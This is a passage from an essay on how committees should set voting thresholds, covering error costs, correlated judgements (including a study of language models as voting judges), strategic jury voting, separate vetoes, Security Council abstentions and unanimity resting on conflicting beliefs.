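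Members who agree about the costs of the two errors and the quality of the evidence can still disagree about the threshold, because their different starting beliefs give them different values of π. On the board from the first section, a needless pause costs 8 units, and failing to make a needed pause costs 92 units more than pausing would have, so R is 8/92, or about 0.087. Suppose each member runs a separate new test that is right 80% of the time and votes according to its result. The board should require four votes to pause if it uses the 2% member's belief, three if it uses the 5%, 10% or 20% member's belief, and two if it uses the 40% member's belief.

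### Unequal and one-sided judgement

Equal votes waste information if some members are better judges than others. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes Nitzan and Paroush's model, in which the best rule gives each member's vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the member is right. One member who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, and in a group of two the better judge decides.

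Few committees could agree on such weights. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that the weighted rule is optimal when members' errors are independent and their true abilities are known. The analysis is much harder when abilities have to be estimated from past performance, and for one natural version of the rule the paper leaves the probability of error as an open problem. Committees that decide rare questions also have little past performance on which to base estimates.

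Members may also be more prone to one error than the other. The model in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) allows for this. The paper gives the example of a doctor who relies on a test that finds a disease too often, and so recognises most sick patients but misdiagnoses many healthy ones.

The best threshold changes a good deal when members err more often in one direction than the other. Suppose five cautious members each approve only 5% of bad changes but reject 40% of good ones. A vote in favour is strong evidence, multiplying the odds that the change is good by 0.60/0.05, or 12. A vote against is weak evidence, multiplying them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. With even initial odds and equal costs, two votes out of five are enough, since the odds become 12² × 0.42³, or about 11 to 1. A committee that requires four votes from these members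 counts their caution twice, first in their judgements and again in the threshold. If the preference for existing options that Samuelson and Zeckhauser found also affects committee members, it would be an argument for a lower threshold.

### Errors that members share

Members often make the same mistakes because they read the same report, trained in the same place or rely on the same instrument. Suppose that on one occasion in five, all five members follow one report that is right 80% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently as before. A unanimous vote in favour then multiplies the odds by about 10 rather than 1,024. At R = 100, no vote would justify the change. At R = 1/100, the board should make the change even if all five members vote against it, because their agreement is too weak as evidence to outweigh the much greater cost of a missed change.

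In this example, a four-to-one vote still multiplies the odds by 64, because the lone dissent shows that the members were not all following the same report. For values of R between about 10 and 64, the board should act on four votes but not on five, which no threshold rule allows. This reversal comes from the example's crude assumption that members copy one source either completely or not at all, but a milder version appears in more realistic models.

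Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that every member's judgement combines a shared component with an individual one. The correlation ρ measures the size of the shared component. As long as ρ is the same for good and bad proposals, more votes in favour are always better evidence that a proposal is good. But if members err together more often on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a sign that they have all made the same mistake.

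Their model also shows how little a larger committee can help. If errors are independent and each member is right more often than not, a big enough majority is almost never wrong. With positive correlation, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and p is one member's accuracy. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this gives about 14%, compared with 20% for one member alone. As ρ approaches 1, every threshold gives the same results as a single member, and the choice between unanimity and simple majority stops mattering.

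Li and Hai tested this on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which approved or rejected items whose correct answers were known. The models checked factual claims and solutions to mathematics problems, reviewed computer code, and told true answers from common misconceptions. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6. When the same model answered repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, so asking it three times was nearly the same as asking it once.

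The study estimated the judges' accuracy and the correlation between their errors on half the items, used these estimates to choose thresholds, and measured the losses on the other half. The cost of wrongly approving an item ranged from a quarter to four times the cost of wrongly rejecting one. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on the study's scale. Choosing the threshold by the costs, as if errors were independent, lowered the loss to 52.50, and allowing for correlation lowered it to 50.77. Over 80% of the improvement therefore came from taking the costs into account, even with the incorrect assumption that errors were independent. Allowing for correlation still changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. The study used machine judges on standard test questions, and human committees may share their errors to a different degree.

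### The cost of delay

The formula assumes a single vote whose timing doesn't matter. Real committees can reject a proposal and wait for a better one, but they lose something by waiting. *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity* (Pongou and Tondji, 2020) opens by quoting two rules of thumb from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). More serious questions should require a vote closer to unanimity, and more urgent ones should require a smaller majority. Many institutions seem to follow the first rule. Nebraska's legislature, for instance, can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by simple majority, but needs three-quarters for larger increases. The two rules conflict when a decision is both serious and urgent, such as whether to evacuate a town below a cracked dam.

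Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, model the cost of waiting directly. In each period, members vote on whether to accept a randomly drawn proposal or wait for the next one. They cannot amend the proposal or compensate anyone who dislikes it. A proposal is worth x + θ to a member, where x is the same for everyone and θ is that member's gain or loss compared with the average. In the main example, x is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 3, and θ anything from −1 to 1.

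A member votes for a proposal if it is worth more to her than waiting. In a large group, somebody will always have a θ close to −1. Under unanimity, even that person must prefer the proposal to waiting, so the group rejects almost everything until the delay has made waiting unattractive. The members eventually accept a proposal with x close to 3, but they lose about 1 by waiting, so the average member ends up with 2. Under simple majority, they also wait for an x close to 3, but they lose almost nothing by doing so because half of them have a positive θ.

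| Share of votes needed | Average value to a member |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 3.0 |
| 67% | 2.7 |
| 75% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 2.0 |

When the threshold is below half, the loss arises instead because members accept mediocre proposals too soon, fearing that a minority will otherwise pass something worse for them. The figures are for very large groups of patient members. In a small group whose members are patient enough, waiting does so little harm that unanimity can be best.

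Simple majority is best in this example because personal gains and losses are symmetric. A later version of the paper, also called *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, gives the general rule that the best threshold equals the probability that a member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal. If most proposals heavily burden three members in ten and give the other seven slightly more than the average benefit, the threshold should be 70%.

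The conclusion reverses if members can divide the gains as they like. Compte and Jehiel compare their model with one in which each period brings a sum of money and a randomly chosen member proposes how to share it. If the sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3, a large and patient group gets an average total of 2 under simple majority and 3 under unanimity. Under simple majority, the proposer needs only half the members' support and can keep the rest of the money, so the group accepts small sums when it would do better to wait. Unanimity requires the proposer to offer every member at least what waiting is worth to them. This is Wicksell's argument, which also depends on members being free to divide the bill. A committee that can only accept or reject a fixed proposal is closer to the search model.

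The bargaining model leaves out the stubbornness that worried Buchanan and Tullock, because its members always calculate correctly how much the others will accept. In the standard version, where members divide a fixed sum, they agree at once under every rule. Agreement takes longer if a proposer has to guess what the others will accept.

Suppose three people vote on how to divide a sum of money, and one of them proposes a division. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and they try again. Each person independently accepts a reasonable offer 80% of the time. Under simple majority, the proposer needs one other vote, so a first proposal that makes one person a reasonable offer fails 20% of the time. Under unanimity, the proposer needs both other votes, and both people accept reasonable offers only 64% of the time, so the first proposal fails 36% of the time. Since each failure loses the group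 money, decision-making costs rise with the threshold on these assumptions, as Buchanan and Tullock expected, even if nobody deliberately holds out for more.

Some of the delay comes from holding the vote open, and a threshold that changes during the vote can reduce it. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) studies votes that arrive over several weeks. Its rule ends voting as soon as the lead is large enough to make a reversal unlikely, given how many people have voted and how much time remains. The paper applies the rule to past referendums on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose users vote on spending and software changes. With a 2% error tolerance, the rule would have settled the median referendum on day 11 of a 28-day voting period, 15 days sooner than the existing system. It would have changed the outcome in fewer than 2% of cases. The rule saves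 time by not waiting for votes that are unlikely to change the result, so it doesn't help a committee whose members have all voted and still disagree.

### Voting in automatic shutdown systems

Engineers face the same choice when they design the systems that shut down a chemical plant or a reactor in an emergency. Several separate channels, each with its own sensor, monitor the plant, and the system trips (shuts the plant down) if enough of them signal danger. The default is that the plant keeps running. A false trip is a wrong change, which interrupts production and carries some risk in restarting, and a failure to trip is a missed change. The formula suits sensors better than people because a sensor's signal doesn't depend on the voting rule, while a person may vote against her own evidence once she considers when her vote would decide the outcome.

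Suppose each channel gives a false alarm in 2% of its checks on a safe plant and misses 1% of real emergencies, independently of the others. Real instruments err far less often, but round figures make the pattern easier to see.

| Channels that must signal danger | False trips | Failures to trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.03% |

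A plant with two safety sensors can shut down when either one signals an emergency, or only when both do. If either signal is enough, the plant is a hundred times less likely to keep running through an emergency than it was with one sensor, but false shutdowns are twice as common. If shutting down requires unanimity, false shutdowns are fifty times rarer than with one sensor, but the plant is twice as likely to keep running through an emergency.

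Adding a third channel and requiring two of the three to signal an emergency before the system trips makes both errors much rarer than with a single channel. If s is a channel's chance of a false alarm and m its chance of missing an emergency, both small, the two-of-three system trips falsely with a probability of about 3s² and fails to trip with a probability of about 3m². One faulty channel can't trip the system or prevent a trip on its own. Plants use this arrangement widely, partly because technicians can take one channel out for testing while the other two keep monitoring. Where an emergency would be catastrophic and a shutdown does little harm, a one-of-two rule is still safer, since it fails to trip with a probability of about m² instead of 3m².

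Faults shared between sensors make these systems less reliable. Engineers account for them with a *beta factor*, the fraction of failures that affect every sensor at once, for example because the same technician calibrated them all wrongly. If a tenth of missed emergencies come from shared faults, the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.11% for one of two, and from 0.03% to 0.12% for two of three. Shared faults then cause nearly all the remaining failures, and neither lowering the threshold nor adding another sensor of the same type prevents them. Designers therefore often combine different kinds of sensor, such as one for pressure and one for temperature.

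## How members vote when each knows something the others do not

A committee member can sometimes help her group more by voting against her own evidence. Her vote changes the outcome only when the other votes do not already settle it, and she may be able to infer something about her colleagues' evidence from how they would have to vote for that to happen.

*Sincere* voting means following one's own evidence, while *strategic* voting also takes account of when one's vote would change the outcome. Strategic voters need not wish to mislead anyone. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models strategic voting in juries. In its model, a unanimity rule can produce more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than simple majority, although people usually defend unanimity as a protection for innocent defendants.

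### A jury of five

Suppose a jury of five acquits by default and can convict only if all five vote to. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset. Each juror forms a private impression that is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and they vote without discussing it. They have the same aims and would convict if the probability of guilt were above 50%, which is the level of reasonable doubt in the model. At this level, convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the cost ratio R from the last section is 1.

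A juror whose impression is that the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if the other four all vote to convict, because a single vote to acquit is enough to acquit. In that case, if the other four are voting sincerely, they must all have evidence of guilt. Their four impressions of guilt and her one of innocence put the odds of guilt at 64 to 1, so she should vote to convict despite her own evidence.

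But the other jurors can reason in the same way. If everyone votes to convict regardless of the evidence, she learns nothing from four votes to convict. Based on her own impression alone, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of innocence, so she should vote to acquit. Neither pattern is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies where nobody can do better by changing only her own.

The equilibrium lies between the two. Jurors with evidence of guilt always vote to convict, and jurors with evidence of innocence do so with some probability σ. A juror then votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability g and an innocent one with probability h, where

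g = 0.8 + 0.2σ and h = 0.2 + 0.8σ.

A juror will leave her vote to chance only if both votes are equally good for her. If she has evidence of innocence and the other four vote to convict, the odds of guilt are ¼ × (g/h)⁴. She is indifferent when these odds equal R, which is 1. That requires (g/h)⁴ = 4, or g/h ≈ 1.41, and solving for σ gives 0.555. In the same position, a juror with evidence of guilt would face odds of 16 to 1, so she has no reason to hesitate. For n jurors with accuracy a and even initial odds, the general condition is

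(g/h)ⁿ⁻¹ = R × a/(1 − a).

A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent therefore votes to convict about 56% of the time. The jury convicts an innocent defendant with probability h⁵ = 0.644⁵ ≈ 11% and acquits a guilty one with probability 1 − g⁵ = 1 − 0.911⁵ ≈ 37%.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendant convicted | Guilty defendant acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, sincere voting | 0.03% | 67% |
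| Unanimity, strategic voting | 11% | 37% |
| Simple majority, sincere voting | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Under simple majority, sincere voting is an equilibrium. A juror's vote matters only when the other four split two to two. Their evidence then cancels out, so her best vote is the one her own evidence supports.

Jurors have good reason to vote strategically under unanimity, because strategic voting lowers their average error rate from about 34% to 24%. It does so by giving up much of the protection for innocent defendants that unanimity was meant to provide. The jury still makes many more mistakes of both kinds than it would under simple majority.

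### Larger juries and stricter standards

Adding jurors makes majority verdicts much more accurate, but it does little for unanimous ones. With the same accuracy and the same level of reasonable doubt, the equilibrium error rates are:

| Jurors | Innocent convicted, unanimity | Guilty acquitted, unanimity | Either error, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 37% | 10% |
| 5 | 11% | 37% | 6% |
| 9 | 13% | 37% | 2% |
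| 25 | 15% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| Very many | 16% | 37% | almost none |

Under unanimity, a juror who holds the deciding vote knows that all the others have voted to convict, so the larger the jury, the less weight she gives to her own doubts. With three jurors, unanimity still leads to fewer convictions of innocent defendants than majority rule, but with five or more it leads to more.

A 50% level of reasonable doubt is far too low for a criminal trial. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 91%. A unanimous jury of five then convicts 0.4% of innocent defendants and acquits 60% of guilty ones. The model's criticism of unanimity is weaker in this case, but it applies again to a jury of twelve, which convicts 0.6% of the innocent and acquits 66% of the guilty. If seven of the twelve votes were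 enough, the jury would convict 0.4% of the innocent and acquit 1.9% of the guilty.

Strategic voting isn't a problem when the threshold suits the harm a wrong decision would do. Unanimity is the best rule for these five members when R is between 64 and 1,024. In that range, a pivotal member with contrary evidence votes sincerely because the odds aren't high enough to justify the change. According to *A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017), David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that, more generally, a committee makes full use of its members' evidence only under a rule that makes sincere voting an equilibrium.

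Strategic voting can make up for a badly chosen threshold. In the last section's example, missing a needed precaution was a hundred times worse than taking it needlessly, and five sincere members had an expected loss of 34 under unanimity. Strategic members would all vote for the precaution whatever their evidence, because even a member with contrary evidence thinks there is a one in five chance that it is needed. The expected loss then falls to 0.5. This depends on everyone reasoning in the same way. If one of the five votes sincerely, the group fails to take the precaution in a fifth of the cases where it is needed, and the expected loss rises to about 10.

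The argument also depends on members having private information. On the board from the first section, everyone has read the same documents, so the 2% member would learn nothing new about the system from four votes to pause it, unless she treats her colleagues' judgement as evidence in itself.

### Strategic voting in the laboratory

This reasoning is difficult for a juror, who has to imagine a situation that may never arise and work out what it would imply. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote this way. They put participants in groups of three or six, required either a majority or unanimity for the equivalent of a conviction, and let some groups deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict although their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer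 had predicted.

The model predicted the groups' decisions less well. Groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. The model predicts this for groups of three, as the table above shows, but it predicts the opposite for groups of six.

Group decisions under unanimity are very sensitive to small changes in how individuals vote, which may explain the mismatch. In the jury of five, if jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict 40% of the time instead of 56%, wrongful convictions fall from 11% to 4%, which is lower than under simple majority, and wrongful acquittals rise from 37% to 47%. People can therefore behave much as the model predicts without producing its most striking result. Groups under unanimity still miss many warranted changes, and Breitmoser and Valasek interpret the experiment as showing that majority rule performed better overall when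 members could not talk first.

### Mistrials and straw votes

Unlike juries in the model, real juries talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree usually causes a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) added each of these features to the model. In both cases, sincere voting became an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then did better than any other rule at avoiding errors.

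Suppose first that five jurors must agree on either verdict, and that a new jury hears the case if they don't. A juror with evidence of innocence might again face four votes to convict. If she votes to acquit, the case goes to another jury. Five sincere jurors agree only about a third of the time, so a verdict takes about three trials on average, but only about one verdict in 1,025 is wrong. She prefers this to convicting now, when the odds of guilt are 64 to 1, so she votes sincerely.

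This assumes that retrials cost nothing and that each new jury forms independent impressions. In practice, a second jury would hear many of the same witnesses and might repeat the first jury's mistake. Mistrials also do not help a committee whose default stays in force after a failed vote, unless the committee will vote again with new evidence.

Discussion is a simpler remedy. Before the real vote, the five jurors could hold a non-binding *straw vote* to show what each of them thinks. If three or more report evidence of guilt, the odds favour guilt and all five vote to convict; otherwise, all five vote to acquit. The jury then convicts 5.8% of innocent defendants and acquits 5.8% of guilty ones, the same as under simple majority. A juror with evidence of innocence may still vote to convict, but she bases her vote on the count instead of guessing what the others know.

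In 2007, Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved that if members can deliberate before voting, groups can reach the same set of equilibrium outcomes under any non-unanimous rule. Suppose five members talk, settle on a decision and then all vote for it. Whether the rule requires three votes or four, no member can change the result alone, so nobody has a reason to depart from the plan. This fails under unanimity, because any member can block a change. The shared set of outcomes includes bad ones as well as good ones, since a group can also settle on ignoring what its members say. The theorem therefore implies that the choice between three votes and four matters less once members can talk, not that talking will help.

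### Why members may not be candid

A straw vote works only if members report their evidence honestly. This is easy when they agree on how much evidence would justify the change, but harder when they disagree. For example, four of five members might want to go ahead if at least three of the five have favourable evidence, while the more cautious fifth member wants at least four.

Under unanimity, one of the four less cautious members can gain by reporting contrary evidence as favourable. If three of her colleagues have favourable evidence, her claim raises the count to four and the cautious member agrees to the change, which she wants because the true count of three is enough for her. If only two colleagues have favourable evidence, the false count is three and the cautious member still blocks the change. The lie can help her and carries little risk, since she can still veto the change herself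 if the discussion goes badly. The other three have the same temptation, so the cautious member cannot trust the count.

Under simple majority, the cautious member has no veto, so she may instead hide favourable evidence to keep the count below three. Neither rule guarantees honesty once members have different standards. But Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen found in 2006 that when members are unsure of one another's preferences, honest discussion is especially hard to sustain if each has a veto. Feddersen had already told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity didn't seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought.

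These results depend on how the members differ. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) describes a group in which some members want the default whatever the evidence shows, and the rest share a common aim. Under majority rule, the committed opponents have a reason to lie about their evidence, because lying is their only way to stop the change. Unanimity makes discussion more honest in this case, because those opponents can share their evidence truthfully and still veto the change.

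Whether members can share their information also depends on the kind of evidence they have. Coughlan showed that in the standard model, members cannot fully share their information if they might still disagree afterwards. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) uses a model that allows for how consistent a member's information is. For a wide range of cases in this model, members can share everything and then vote sincerely, even though some of them may still want different decisions.

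People also seem to be more honest than the theory predicts. Breitmoser and Valasek report that straw votes in the experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, and chat between members in a 2011 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Yariv, largely removed the gap between majority and unanimity. Goeree and Yariv's participants mostly told the truth even when their preferences conflicted and they had reasons to lie, possibly because some disliked lying. Laboratory groups have little at stake and no history, so members of a real committee with careers or budgets to protect may be less open.

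### When unanimity improves candour

In the models so far, members care only about what the group decides, but real members often also care about how they themselves voted. An expert on a drug committee may think a medicine should be approved but fear blame for voting for it if it turns out to have severe side effects. Under majority rule, she can vote against it and leave the others to approve it. If enough members do this, the committee rejects a drug that all of them think it should approve.

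Under unanimity, unlike under other voting rules, no member can leave approval to the others, because it needs every vote. Breitmoser and Valasek built a model around this difference and tested it on 186 people in Berlin. Participants played 50 rounds in groups of three that changed each round. In each round the right answer was either red, the default, or blue, and each member got a private clue that was right 60% of the time. Members then each announced a clue, truthfully or not, and voted. Everyone earned money if the group chose the right colour, and anyone who voted red also earned a personal bonus, whatever the group decided. The bonus represented the safety of not having voted for a change.

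With the smaller bonus, a correct decision paid each member 40 cents and a red vote paid 10. With the larger bonus, the amounts were 35 and 15. Under majority rule, two blue votes were enough for the group to choose blue, so a member did best by voting red while the other two voted blue. A participant with a red clue could try to arrange this by claiming that her clue was blue. This couldn't work under unanimity, because the group chose blue only if she voted blue too.

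| | Majority, smaller bonus | Unanimity, smaller bonus | Majority, larger bonus | Unanimity, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest about a red clue | 90% | 96% | 79% | 94% |
| Honest about a blue clue | 84% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Chose red when red was best | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
| Chose blue when blue was best | 61% | 83% | 60% | 83% |

The rules differed in the ways the model predicted. More participants with red clues lied under majority than under unanimity, and more lied when the bonus was larger. Groups under majority also missed many more of the cases in which blue was best. Breitmoser and Valasek estimated that between 20% and 26% of participants followed the free-riding strategy under majority, and essentially none did under unanimity. Participants seemed to notice the difference, since they gave their colleagues' announcements more weight under unanimity.

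Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real committees. First, "best" here means best for the members, including their bonuses, and by that measure blue was the better choice only when all three had blue clues. Outsiders who cared only about the right answer would have wanted blue with two. Second, the unanimity groups had up to three ballots to reach agreement. If they failed, the rules counted everyone as having voted red and paid them the bonus. The extra ballots gave members another way to communicate, which Breitmoser and Valasek examined separately. Even so, the study gives a good reason to use unanimity in committees whose members fear personal blame for a change, if they want the same decisions and talk before voting.

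Unanimity could also help discussion by making it last longer. Breitmoser and Valasek cite a 2017 paper by Chan and co-authors in which the rule gives patient members more control over when deliberation ends, so the group hears more evidence before it decides.

### Majority rule with a separate veto

Under unanimity, a member who votes no both reports contrary evidence and blocks the change. When members can't talk freely, a member with mild doubts must therefore either hide them or stop the whole group. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose letting each member vote yes, no or veto. The change passes if nobody vetoes it and at least k members vote yes, where k is a simple majority in the basic version.

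In their leading example, three members with the same aims each have evidence that is right two times out of three. With the separate veto, each member votes according to their evidence and nobody vetoes, so the group follows the majority of the evidence and decides correctly 74% of the time. Under unanimity, members with evidence against the change still vote yes about a third of the time, and the group decides correctly 65% of the time. In the jury of five, the separate veto would reduce wrong changes from 11% to 5.8% and missed changes from 37% to 5.8%.

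The rule still protects members who would lose from the change. Members who want the default whatever the evidence shows will use the veto, just as they would vote no under unanimity, so the default stays under either rule. Members with the common aim can ignore the possibility of such opponents when they vote, because their votes matter only if there are none. Switching from unanimity to the new rule leaves opponents as safe as before and improves the group's decisions when there are no such opponents. Bouton and colleagues prove that no member would be worse off, even one who already knows her own aims and evidence.

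A member who shares the group's aim will also use the veto if her evidence is strong enough. Suppose five inspectors each examine a bridge before it opens. An inspector finds a fault in 52% of unsafe bridges and wrongly reports one in 3.2% of safe ones. A reported fault multiplies the odds that the bridge is unsafe by about 16, and a clean report multiplies the odds that it is safe by about 2, so one reported fault offsets four clean reports. If fault reports were any more reliable, an inspector who found a fault should always veto the opening, because four clean reports from the others could not outweigh hers. When fault reports are this much stronger than clean ones, the new rule gives the same results as unanimity, which is then the right rule. When the evidence is weaker, the new rule works much like majority voting. The group therefore does not have to choose between unanimity and majority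 voting in advance, because members can vote in either way depending on what they know.

The number of yes votes required, k, still matters. Bouton and colleagues show that when members have the same standards, some value of k always lets the group make the best use of its evidence, but that value differs from one kind of decision to another. A body that keeps k fixed will therefore use its evidence somewhat less well than it could in many of its decisions, though the loss shrinks as the group gets larger.

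These advantages depend on members having independent evidence and at least some shared aims, and on something preventing full and honest discussion. If members have the same standards and nothing hinders discussion, they can share their evidence first and reach the same decisions under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues accept that their rule can then be seen as a formal substitute for discussion. They argue that real bodies often need one, because time is short, some information is secret, and members with different training may not understand each other's evidence.

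The main results also assume that members are equally cautious. Bouton and colleagues dropped this assumption for groups of three, letting some members worry more than others about a wrong change. They could prove the result only for part of the range, so they compared the two rules numerically across a fine grid of cases, and the separate veto did better in every one. They also proved that the separate veto does better in large enough groups whose members vary in caution.

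The new rule has a second equilibrium in which members use only yes and veto, never no. They then vote as they would under unanimity, and their decisions are just as poor. Bouton and colleagues think this equilibrium is less likely, but in a body where members are used to treating a no as a veto, a new ballot paper might change little at first.

In the 2014 version, Bouton and colleagues also consider whether members would bother to collect evidence. Citing earlier work by Nicola Persico, they note that unanimity gives members the best incentive to do so only when the evidence available to each member is precise enough. Members with precise evidence would treat the new rule much like unanimity, so the incentive should be similar in those cases.

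### Abstention at the Security Council

The UN Security Council already works in much this way. A resolution needs nine yes votes from its fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent ones. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but doesn't want to stop it can abstain, which withholds a yes vote without vetoing the resolution. Bouton and colleagues point out that the UN Charter suggests an abstention by a permanent member would block a resolution, and that the Council developed the current practice itself. In 1947, for example, the United Kingdom abstained on a resolution calling for an end to a war and said it did not want its abstention to invalidate the result.

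Permanent members have used this option often. Of the 1,068 resolutions the Council adopted between 1946 and 1997, 300 passed without the explicit support of all five. In December 1973, one passed with all five abstaining. The European Union introduced a similar option for foreign policy in the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam. A member state can abstain "constructively" without blocking a decision, but the proposal fails if more than a third of the members abstain this way.

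One early observer thought the Council would have adopted very few substantive decisions in its first four years if abstentions had counted as vetoes. That shows the practice let more resolutions through, but not that the extra resolutions were good, and governments may abstain for diplomatic reasons that have little to do with evidence. A companion series of laboratory experiments provides better evidence on the quality of decisions. Bouton and colleagues compared the two rules directly and, by and large, found strong support for the separate veto.

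The same approach could protect groups that do not need a veto for every member. Bouton and colleagues suggest replacing the veto with a strong objection, so that a change fails only if more than a set number of members object strongly. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this would protect minorities of a chosen size and still make good use of members' evidence. None of these rules helps much when a board's members have already shared all their evidence, because a mild no then adds no new information.

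## Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

Members who have shared all their evidence may still give different probabilities to the same event. These differences do not always show up in the vote, because two members can support the same decision for reasons that cannot both be right. Under a unanimity rule, members who all vote to override the default can do so even if their reasons conflict.

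### Why sharing evidence may not be enough

Aumann's theorem rules out lasting disagreement only among people with a common prior. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example of how a common prior leads to agreement, to which numbers are added here. An urn contains 10% white balls and 90% black ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. They then estimate the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two).

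Someone who drew a white ball gives 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew a black ball gives 90%. Suppose both announce 10%. Each then infers that the other drew white and raises their estimate to 100%. They can infer this because they agree about what is in the urn, so only a white ball would explain an estimate of 10%.

People who have different priors may learn nothing from hearing each other's estimates, because each can attribute the other's estimate to a different prior.

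New evidence can change both people's estimates without bringing them closer together. Suppose the members of the board of five who put the risk at 2% and 40% see another test result, and agree that it is ten times as likely if the system will cause serious harm as if it won't. Both multiply their odds by ten, which raises one estimate from 2% to 17% and the other from 40% to 87%. The gap between them grows from 38 percentage points to 70, but they now agree on what to do because both estimates are above the 8% break-even point.

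Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong's *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014) lists three sources of different beliefs: different priors, different information, and mistakes in interpreting evidence, such as overconfidence in a noisy signal. People can still disagree after sharing their evidence, because of either different priors or mistakes. These two causes are often hard to tell apart, although a mistake should be corrected and a different prior may be as reasonable as one's own.

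### What voting records can reveal

One split vote cannot show whether members differ in their beliefs or their aims. Deb and Renou (2021) worked out what a longer record can show.

In Deb and Renou's basic model, all members share the same belief at each decision, and each member has a fixed break-even probability. Suppose Ana votes to pause one system and leave a second running, while Ben votes the other way on both. Ana's votes imply that the first system is more likely to cause harm, because its probability of harm is above her break-even and the second system's is below it. Ben's votes imply the opposite. They therefore cannot have shared the same belief at each decision while each keeping a fixed break-even. Deb and Renou prove that this kind of swap is the only pattern the model cannot explain.

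A swap does not show which assumption was wrong. In Deb and Renou's example, two employers read the same applications. The first invites a man and rejects a woman, while the second invites that woman and rejects that man. The employers may have held the same beliefs about the applicants but applied different standards to men and women, which would suggest discrimination. They may also have disagreed about how good the applicants were.

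A record without swaps shows even less. If Ana votes for every pause that Ben supports and for some that he opposes, she may have a lower break-even, or she may always think harm more likely than he does. If members can have any kind of private information, every voting record is consistent with identical aims. These results also assume that members vote sincerely. A board that wants to know why its members disagree would do better to ask each of them to estimate the probability of harm and, separately, the size of the losses.

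### Unanimous for opposite reasons

Economists usually accept the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should too. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) questions this principle with the example of a duel.

Two gentlemen have agreed to fight at dawn, though either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who expects to win with probability p values the duel at

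p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5,

which is positive only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. They cannot both be right. If they held the same belief, whatever it was, their two values would add up to −4, so at least one of them would want to back down.

The men agree to the duel because they want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs about which will occur. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. Gilboa and colleagues claim that society cannot use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they do not claim that society should stop it.

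In Mongin's example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to make life a little more convenient and leave their way of life intact. Everyone favours the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do.

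Mongin argues that anyone who judges on behalf of a group needs reasons for the judgement. People's preferences are not reason enough, so the judge has to look at why people hold them. If their reasons contradict one another, those reasons support neither the shared conclusion nor its opposite. The argument does not assume that anyone is irrational.

Cases like this are easy to construct. Suppose two people prefer different outcomes, and the first thinks an event will probably happen while the second thinks it probably won't. An arrangement could produce the first person's preferred outcome if the event happens and the second person's if it doesn't. Both will prefer this to an arrangement with the outcomes swapped, because each thinks it makes their own preferred outcome more likely.

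One could object that people have a right to settle their own affairs, and that a unanimous vote is the clearest way to use it. Mongin treats this as a separate principle, democratic sovereignty, and does not reject it. A unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate without showing that it is a good one. Legitimacy may be enough for the duellists, at least if nobody else is affected. But a safety board decides on behalf of outsiders, who rely on its agreement partly as evidence that the decision is sound, and spurious unanimity is poor evidence of that.

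### Averaging beliefs and aims

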